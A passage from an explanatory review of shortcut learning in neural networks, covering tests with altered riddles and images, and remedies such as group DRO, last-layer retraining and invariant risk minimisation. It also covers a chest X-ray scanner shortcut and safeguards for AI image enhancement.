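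Fascendini and colleagues consider a broader version of the objection, that text that looks like a riddle nearly always contains a trick, so looking for one usually works. They reply that the models still went by the form of the question instead of checking whether it needed a trick. A strong prior is useful when the input is unclear, as in the worked example with noise, but these riddles were short and clear.

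### How people do on the same tests

People can also be misled by familiar forms, especially when they have little time. Vo and colleagues showed 78 volunteers pictures of normal and altered animals for 0.2 to 2 seconds and asked how many legs they had seen. The results for the altered animals follow.

| Viewing time | Accuracy (%) | Familiar answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 50.00 | 34.44 |
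| 0.5 seconds | 70.00 | 17.50 |
| 1 second | 82.86 | 14.29 |
| 2 seconds | 93.75 | 5.00 |

When people saw the pictures for a fifth of a second, about a third of their answers were the familiar ones. They avoided most of these errors when they had two seconds, so the pictures were not ambiguous. The five models had averaged 2.12% on the same animals. Alzahrani and colleagues compare the models' behaviour to this quick recognition rather than to slower, more deliberate thinking. The comparison describes the errors well, although a model's computation has no obvious equivalent of a longer look.

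In CounterCount, people scored 98.9% on normal pictures and 97.5% on altered ones. These scores are for the majority vote of 25 people on each picture, so they are higher than a typical individual's score. If each person were right 70% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. The small difference between the two scores is therefore more telling than how high they are.

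People did better on the altered riddles than on the real ones, the opposite of the models' pattern. Fascendini and colleagues gave 100 adults three real and three altered riddles each. The adults scored 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. Many of their errors on the real riddles came from taking the question too literally.

This comparison is less direct than it looks, because most of the participants apparently did not know the riddles and so had no memorised answer to recite. The researchers left out the few trials in which someone did know the riddle. People who knew the originals well and were then given the altered versions without warning would be a closer match to the models.

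### Reasoning and newer models

Most of these scores date from 2025 and are for models that their makers have since replaced. Later that year, Vo and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5, which averaged 30.72%, with 84.72% on the chess pieces and 4.76% on the animals. The two 2026 studies include newer models, such as GPT-5.6 Luna in CounterCount and GPT-5.4 in the riddle study, but their main results come from models answering without extended reasoning.

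It is hard to tell how much such reasoning helps. In *Phantom Recall*, o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved only 3 that o3 missed, but the two models differ in more than reasoning. The effects were smaller when the same model was tested with and without reasoning. On Yan and colleagues' altered text puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 26.83% without extended reasoning and 25.06% with it. In CounterCount, reasoning raised the average accuracy of four open models by 3.8 points.

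Examining the picture again may help more than writing more. Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini tools for zooming in and cropping, and it used them on about 30% of the questions. Its accuracy averaged 51.59% on those questions, compared with 25.08% on all questions. The model chose when to use the tools, so it may have used them on questions that suited them.

AI models now prove major open theorems, so they can reason, but a model may still recite an old answer to an easy problem it seems to recognise. This is hard to correct. When Yan and colleagues gave models the original puzzle and its solution alongside the altered version and told them to follow the wording exactly, o1 still got about half of the altered puzzles wrong.

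## Testing for the failure and correcting it

If a shortcut and the right rule give the same answer on every training example, those examples are not enough to distinguish them. Doing so requires new data, structure built into the model or what people already know.

### Rules that fit equally well

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, state this limit formally. For data from a distribution $p$, they collect all the rules with a low average loss into one set:

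$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : L_p(f) \le \varepsilon\}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ contains every rule the network can represent, $L_p(f)$ is the average loss of rule $f$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. All the rules in the set give nearly the same answers on data from $p$, including examples held out of training, so a good test score cannot distinguish between them. If every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, the set contains both a rule that identifies the animal and a rule that identifies the background. One labelled picture of a cow in the desert is enough to tell these two rules apart.

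That one picture helps only if both rules are available to choose from, and ordinary training produces just one, usually the easier. Lee and colleagues therefore train a network with several outputs, called heads:

1. Every head learns to give the right answers on the training data.
2. On unlabelled pictures from the conditions of use, training pushes the heads' answers towards statistical independence. Rewarding opposite answers would not work, because a head that always contradicts another relies on the same features.
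3. People label the few pictures on which the heads disagree most, and keep the head that gets most of them right.

In tests where the spurious feature matched every training label, this method did better with four such labels than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. But it requires unlabelled pictures in which one feature appears without the other, and nobody has such pictures of the real Moon.

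A model's architecture can also determine whether it learns to copy its input or to return a memorised output. A shallow convolutional network trained on a single image of a 7 learned to copy its input because it applied the same small filters at every position, although returning the 7 every time would have fitted the data just as well.

### Four tests of what a model uses

| Test | Result that counts against the model | What the result shows | What it leaves open |
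|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or scramble part of the input | the score barely changes | the model did not need that part on this test | whether it uses the part on other inputs |
| Alter the input so that the usual answer is wrong | the model still gives the usual answer | the altered part did not decide the answer | whether the model missed the change or detected it without using it |
| Compare with a baseline that ignores the input | the baseline scores about as well | the score is no evidence that the model uses the input | whether the model earns its score in the same way |
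| Vary the input and measure the output | the output hardly moves | the model is insensitive to these changes | whether an ideal model would respond more |

Blanking out part of an input may not remove its influence, because the network can still respond to the blank area. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives the example of pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half. If a tester blacks out the digit, the network may treat the black area as a 1, since a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0. Shuffling the digits between pictures avoids this problem, because both halves of each picture still look normal.

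A high score after the essential part of the input has been removed is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than a drop in the score, which may only mean that the altered input is unusual. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (Sourget, Claßen et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which networks still performed well on chest X-rays with the lungs removed, even though a clinical expert could not make a diagnosis from those images.

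In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) added a white 4-by-4-pixel patch to each training picture, in a position that depended on the class. Their networks were almost perfect on new pictures with the patch and much worse on pictures without it, which shows that they relied on the patch. Vision transformers lost the most accuracy and convolutional networks the least, and the gap grew with longer training. To find out whether the patch also outweighs the object, a tester would have to contradict the shortcut by moving the patch to another class's position and counting how often the network predicts that class. Counting usual answers separately from other errors, as in the tests with altered animals and riddles, helps to distinguish a shortcut from a task that is hard.

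The simplest baseline is the optimal constant solution, the single output that gives the lowest average loss when used for every input. A stronger baseline is a model given only the suspected shortcut, such as the background, the name of the hospital or a robot's camera image without its instruction. For reconstruction, a comparable baseline returns the nearest training example. A model that beats all of these is using something else in the input, though this could be another shortcut.

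The fourth test needs a standard of comparison, because even an ideal predictor's outputs vary less than the right answers do. In the worked example with noise, the narrowest training data had a variance of 0.01 and the noise had a variance of 1. The best possible outputs have a variance of about 0.0001, a hundredth of the variance of the true values, so a nearly constant output is not a fault in that case. The test is more informative when the input is clear enough that the output ought to change. If a crater is missing from a sharp picture and the model's output does not reflect this, noise cannot explain the error.

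### The weakness of attribution maps

An attribution map colours the parts of an input that supposedly contributed most to an answer. These maps are popular because they are quick to make and easy to look at. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, note that maps based on gradients are only weakly faithful to what the network computes. Tiny changes to the input can also change a map, and some maps fail sanity checks, such as replacing the trained weights with random ones, which should change the map.

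Even a faithful saliency map shows only which parts of an image a model relied on, not which features it used there. It can't separate an object's colour from its shape, for example, because both occupy the same pixels. In the pneumonia study, the metal token in the corner stood out, but most other regions of the X-ray were also enough to identify the hospital.

Maps are more useful for choosing what to alter next. Chen and colleagues search for a small set of regions whose removal pushes a network from the right answer towards a similar one, such as from "goose" to "coot". They then blur or fill those regions and train the network to give the right answer from the rest of the picture. With one large pretrained model, they report gains of 5.7% on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 18% on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renditions. One risk is that a region that changes the answer may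 be the core feature.

### Cues that people cannot see

Testers can only alter the cues they think of, and they may not think of the camera that took a photograph. Stojnić and colleagues studied vision encoders, which turn pictures into lists of numbers for other programs to use. A simple classifier could predict the make of the camera, the aperture and other settings from those numbers far more often than chance.

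Camera settings help a network recognise what a picture shows because people photograph different things in different ways. Among about 40 million captioned web pictures with camera records, football photographs tended to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, and pictures of birds differed from pictures of kitchens in exposure time.

An encoder can contain information about the camera without that information causing errors, so the researchers measured its presence and its effect separately. To measure the effect, they gave the encoder a photograph from one type of camera and had it find a picture of the same subject from another type. The wrong candidates came either from the same type of camera as the first photograph or from a different type. The difference in success between the two cases shows how much the camera type interferes with matching by subject.

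They also trained networks on three sets of 6.4 million web pictures. The link between subject and camera settings was weaker than usual in one set, normal in another and stronger in the third. The strongest link consistently produced the most distraction. The network trained with the weakest link was the best at recognising subjects.

Randomly changing colours, blurring images and removing colour during training greatly reduced sensitivity to the traces left by cameras and image processing. It also raised a standard network's accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. However, encoders that respond more to these traces are better at detecting AI-generated pictures.

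### Four remedies on a hundred pictures

Suppose a training set has 100 pictures of cows and camels, 95 with a background typical for the animal and 5 with a background typical for the other one. A rule that uses only the background gets the 95 right and the 5 wrong. Suppose also that the animal is sometimes hard to make out, so a rule that uses only the animal gets 80% right in both groups, with 19 errors on the typical pictures and 1 on the atypical ones. Ordinary training favours the background rule because that rule makes 5 errors and the animal rule makes 20.

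**Minimising the worst group's loss.** Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use a method called group DRO, which replaces the average loss with

$$\min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell_i(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the network's parameters, $g$ is a group, $n_g$ is its size and $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. People first label the group of every training example. During training, the program tracks each group's loss and gives more weight to the groups that are doing worst. In the example, the background rule has an error of 100% in its worst group and the animal rule has 20%, so the animal rule wins.

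**Upweighting a first model's errors.** Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid labelling the groups in the training set. They train a first model for a short time and collect the examples it gets wrong in a set $E$. They then train a second model on the loss

$$\lambda\sum_{i \in E}\ell_i + \sum_{i \notin E}\ell_i$$

If the first model uses the background, $E$ contains the five atypical pictures. The background rule then has a weighted error of $5\lambda$ and the animal rule has $\lambda + 19$, so the animal rule has the lower error when $\lambda$ is above 4.75. The method still needs some group labels, because Liu and colleagues found that a small validation set with known groups was essential for choosing $\lambda$ and how long to train the first model.

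**Retraining only the last layer.** Kirichenko and colleagues train a network in the ordinary way, then replace its last layer with a new one trained on a small set with equal numbers from each group. They keep the earlier layers fixed. With five typical and five atypical pictures, the background rule gets 5 of 10 wrong and the animal rule gets 2. The method works only if the earlier layers already detect the animal. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) retrain on features from all the layers because, they point out, networks sometimes discard important features before the last layer.

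**Seeking a rule that is stable across environments.** Suppose the pictures come from two farms, with 50 from each. The background matches the animal in 49 pictures from the first farm and 46 from the second, or 98% and 92%. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proposes learning only from features whose relation to the answer is the same everywhere. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the formal version. One function, $\phi$, turns a picture into features, and a second, $w$, turns the features into an answer. Training looks for the pair with the lowest total loss across all environments, on the condition that

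$$L_e(\phi, w) \le L_e(\phi, v) \text{ for every } e \text{ and every } v$$

where $L_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$ and $v$ is any function that could replace $w$. The condition requires a single $w$ to be the best possible one in every environment. If $\phi$ keeps only the background, the best $w$ is 98% confident on the first farm and 92% confident on the second, so no single $w$ meets the condition. If $\phi$ keeps only the animal, the best $w$ is 80% confident on both farms and the condition holds.

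### When there are no atypical pictures

Now suppose that the background is typical in all 100 pictures. The background rule makes no errors and the animal rule still makes 20. All four remedies fail:

- The atypical group is empty, so the worst group's loss under the background rule is zero.
- The first model makes no errors, so $E$ is empty and $\lambda$ multiplies nothing.
- Nobody can select a balanced set from these pictures.
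- The background matches the animal 100% of the time on both farms, so it counts as stable.

No other choice of weights would help, because the background rule's total loss is $\sum_i w_i \times 0 = 0$ whatever weight $w_i$ each picture receives, so even a perfect animal rule could only tie with it. The remedies had worked only because of the information in the five atypical pictures.

*ZIN* (2022) proves a similar limit for methods that divide a dataset into environments automatically. If a spurious feature is equally reliable under every possible division, the method includes it, because the feature improves prediction and incurs no penalty.

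Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, calculate how much the environments need to differ. They study a simplified linear model in which $\gamma$ measures how far the spurious features shift between environments. When $\gamma$ is zero, even unlimited data may not identify the right rule. When the shifts are large enough in every spurious direction, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

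$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments. Doubling the differences between environments therefore saves as much data as having four times as many environments. A hospital network that wants a robust model would do better to add a few very different hospitals than many similar ones. Zhou and colleagues also construct problems in which the data determine the right rule but no fast algorithm can find it, provided that a related problem is as hard as they assume.

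Kirichenko and colleagues tested cases similar to the two above using Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting birds onto photographs of land or water. The table gives accuracy on the worst group as a percentage.

| Training backgrounds that match the bird | Tested on land and water | Tested on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94 |

The last column is consistent with the limit. The network trained without atypical pictures could still recognise the birds because the researchers started from a network already trained on ImageNet, which supplied knowledge from outside the dataset.

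They also trained networks from scratch on pictures with a digit in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label, accuracy on the worst group was 0%. Training a new last layer on balanced data still recovered the harder feature well when the bottom image was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a car or a truck. A network may therefore learn the harder feature without using it, but if the shortcut is much easier, the network may learn little of that feature.

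### How the remedies do in practice

The counts for the hundred pictures are based on a network that applies one rule to every picture. A large network can also use the background for the 95 typical pictures and memorise the other 5, as in the experiment by Bayat and colleagues. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) shows for a simple model that this can require less memorisation than relying on a noisy core feature. In the example, the background rule leaves 5 pictures to memorise and the animal rule leaves 20. Once the network has memorised the 5 atypical pictures, the loss on every picture is close to zero, so reweighting the pictures has almost no effect even though the training data includes atypical ones.

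Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO worked better when training stopped early. In networks that classified hair colour, group DRO and ordinary training both scored 41.1% on blond men, the worst group, after full training. With early stopping, group DRO scored 88.3% and ordinary training 25.0%. In Waterbirds, only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show waterbirds on land. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy there was 76.9% after full training, compared with 60.0% for ordinary training, and it rose to 86.0% with early stopping.

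Kirichenko and colleagues compared several methods on the same two tasks. The scores are again for the worst group, in per cent.

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | Hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 74.9 | 46.9 |
| Upweighting errors | validation set | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| Group DRO | training and validation sets | 91.4 | 88.9 |
| Retraining the last layer | validation set | 92.9 | 88.3 |

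Retraining the last layer on Waterbirds made the model more robust but lowered its average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the average gives most weight to the groups in which the background correctly indicates the type of bird. A company that tests only average accuracy would therefore reject the more robust model.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that retraining the last layer gave large gains when the new data was better balanced between groups than the original training data, but no gain when the balance was the same. Earlier studies had reported that retraining could help even with equally unbalanced data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues first suspected a hidden benefit in how the final layer learns from new examples, but their experiments did not support this. Two methods that seemed to do without group labels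 worked mainly by improving the balance indirectly.

Methods that use a first model's errors to find atypical examples depend on those errors falling mostly on atypical examples. *Complexity Matters* (2024) finds that upweighting errors identifies these examples well when the shortcut is much easier to learn than the core feature. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) adds that a single score per example cannot measure the strength of both the core and spurious features, and that the spurious feature dominates the score.

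Invariance methods work less well in practice than their theory suggests. According to *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), the objective of *Invariant Risk Minimization* needs extensive tuning to give competitive results and often misses the stable features it is meant to find. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) argues that treating each picture as its own environment could be enough, which would avoid the need to label separate environments. This could not help with the hundred typical pictures, however, because the background matches the label in every one of them.

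### Mixing examples, and several shortcuts at once

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, change the examples themselves instead of their weights. A small language model first sorts the training texts into those it gets right, which count as typical, and those it gets wrong. For each typical text, the program picks an atypical one with the same label and mixes the network's internal representations of the two:

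$$z = (1-\lambda)\,z_{typical} + \lambda\,z_{atypical}$$

The share $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 0.5, so the typical text always contributes more. If most harmless comments in the data mention men, mixing in harmless comments that mention women makes the word "male" a less reliable clue that a comment is harmless.

On three tasks that involve comparing sentences, the method averaged 67.1% on tests where the usual shortcuts fail, compared with 63.2% for group DRO and 50.7% for ordinary training. Accuracy on ordinary tests hardly changed (87.4% versus 87.8%). Larger models also improved, up to 3 billion parameters, still small by current standards. If the first model makes no errors, the method has nothing to mix in.

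Most remedies target one shortcut, but real data usually contains several. *MiMu* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023), which found that suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another. Zhao and colleagues also trained image models with misleading backgrounds, watermarks or both. Backgrounds did more harm than watermarks, and models trained with both usually performed in between. The watermarks seem to have reduced the models' reliance on backgrounds, so removing only the watermarks could increase it.

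One remedy that doesn't require a list of shortcuts is to train a first model with a penalty on confident errors, then train a second model to imitate it while randomly hiding parts of the input from the second model's attention. This discourages the second model from depending on any single region, but it may do little against a cue that covers the whole image.

Stojnić and colleagues found the opposite effect with camera and processing traces. They added a single layer to finished encoders and trained it to hide the JPEG settings. This also reduced the encoders' sensitivity to resizing and camera type. The two findings may be compatible. JPEG and camera traces are both fine pixel-level signals, so suppressing one can suppress the other, whereas a background and a watermark are separate features that compete. In either case, engineers need to retest for every known shortcut after correcting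 one.

### More data from a second scanner

Collecting more varied data corrects a shortcut only if the variety breaks the link between the shortcut feature and the label. In March 2026, Sourget and colleagues studied 108,076 chest X-rays that a Spanish hospital had taken with two scanners. They trained networks to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Each scanner contributed about 43,000 training images, but 270 images from the Philips scanner showed the condition, compared with only 36 from the Imaging Dynamics scanner.

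| Training data | AUC on all test images | AUC on Philips images | AUC on Imaging Dynamics images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scanners | 0.796 | 0.636 | 0.525 |
| Philips only | 0.652 | 0.607 | 0.666 |
| Imaging Dynamics only | 0.546 | 0.516 | 0.569 |

The large gain from combining the scanners in the first column of scores may come from a scanner shortcut. The combined network did much worse on each scanner's images separately than on the two together, which is what such a shortcut would produce. Of the 77 test images with a collapsed lung, 74 came from the Philips scanner, so ranking patients by scanner alone would give an AUC of about 0.73.

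The network that had never trained on images from the second scanner did better on them than the network that had. This comparison includes only three images with the condition, so chance could explain the difference. The researchers saw a similar separation between the scanners among the thousands of healthy patients, which is stronger evidence of a shortcut.

The study also tested whether diversity metrics can predict which training set will work best. One of them, the Vendi Score, compares every pair of examples and summarises the resulting table of similarities by its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, scaled to add up to 1:

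$$\text{Vendi Score} = e^{-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i}$$

The diversity metric gives a set of identical pictures a score of 1 and a set of $n$ pictures with nothing in common a score of $n$. In one version of the metric, the Philips images alone scored 6.07 and the full set scored 5.24, even though the network trained on the full set had the higher AUC. Most of the image and metadata metrics had a rank correlation of 0.4 or less with AUC. One image metric, the Fréchet Inception Distance, did better, but it compares the training images with the test images, so it requires a sample from the conditions of use. None of these correlations is precise, because there were only five training sets to rank.

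A metric that scores only the pictures cannot detect uniform pairings of pictures and labels, because it would give a set of cows and camels the same score whatever their labels. Counting how often a label occurs in each group of images is more useful. The condition appeared in 0.63% of the Philips training images and 0.08% of the others, and this difference reveals the shortcut before any training. Equalising the two rates would remove the shortcut, as it did when Zech and colleagues balanced the rates across their hospitals.

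### When variety cannot be had

Engineers can't photograph a Moon with different craters, but they could erase or move craters in sharp photographs, degrade the edited images and train a network to undo the degradation. Memorising one map of the craters would then no longer lower the loss. The network would also lose much of its ability to sharpen a blurred Moon, because that ability came from the map. Where such editing is impractical or the map is too useful to give up, engineers can use three other safeguards.

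Software can require its output to agree with the measurement. If the camera that records only the average of two pixels records 0.5 and the network returns $(0.8, 0.5)$, the output's average is 0.65. The software then subtracts 0.15 from each pixel to get $(0.65, 0.35)$, which averages 0.5. A phone could do something similar by blurring its enhanced image of the Moon as the lens would, comparing the result with the original frame, and correcting the enhanced image for any difference. This would restore a large new mark that the template had covered, but it would not remove small false craters, because they disappear in the blur and leave no difference to correct.

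A phone can at least label those craters as added. With a model of how the camera blurs, its software can work out which part of the output the measurement supports and which part came from the prior. The phone could then highlight the added part, or save the plain photograph beside the enhanced one, as Google's Pixel 10 Pro does. Another common approach is to generate several versions and mark where they differ, but this works badly after uniform training because every version may contain the same memorised craters.

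The last safeguard is to abstain. A camera would return the plain photograph, and a medical scanner would indicate that a longer scan is needed. The instrument's limits are a better guide to when this is necessary than the network's own confidence, because a network trained on only one answer can give it confidently even when the input doesn't support it. For example, a phone's makers know roughly how small a crater its lens can resolve, so the software could leave out anything smaller.
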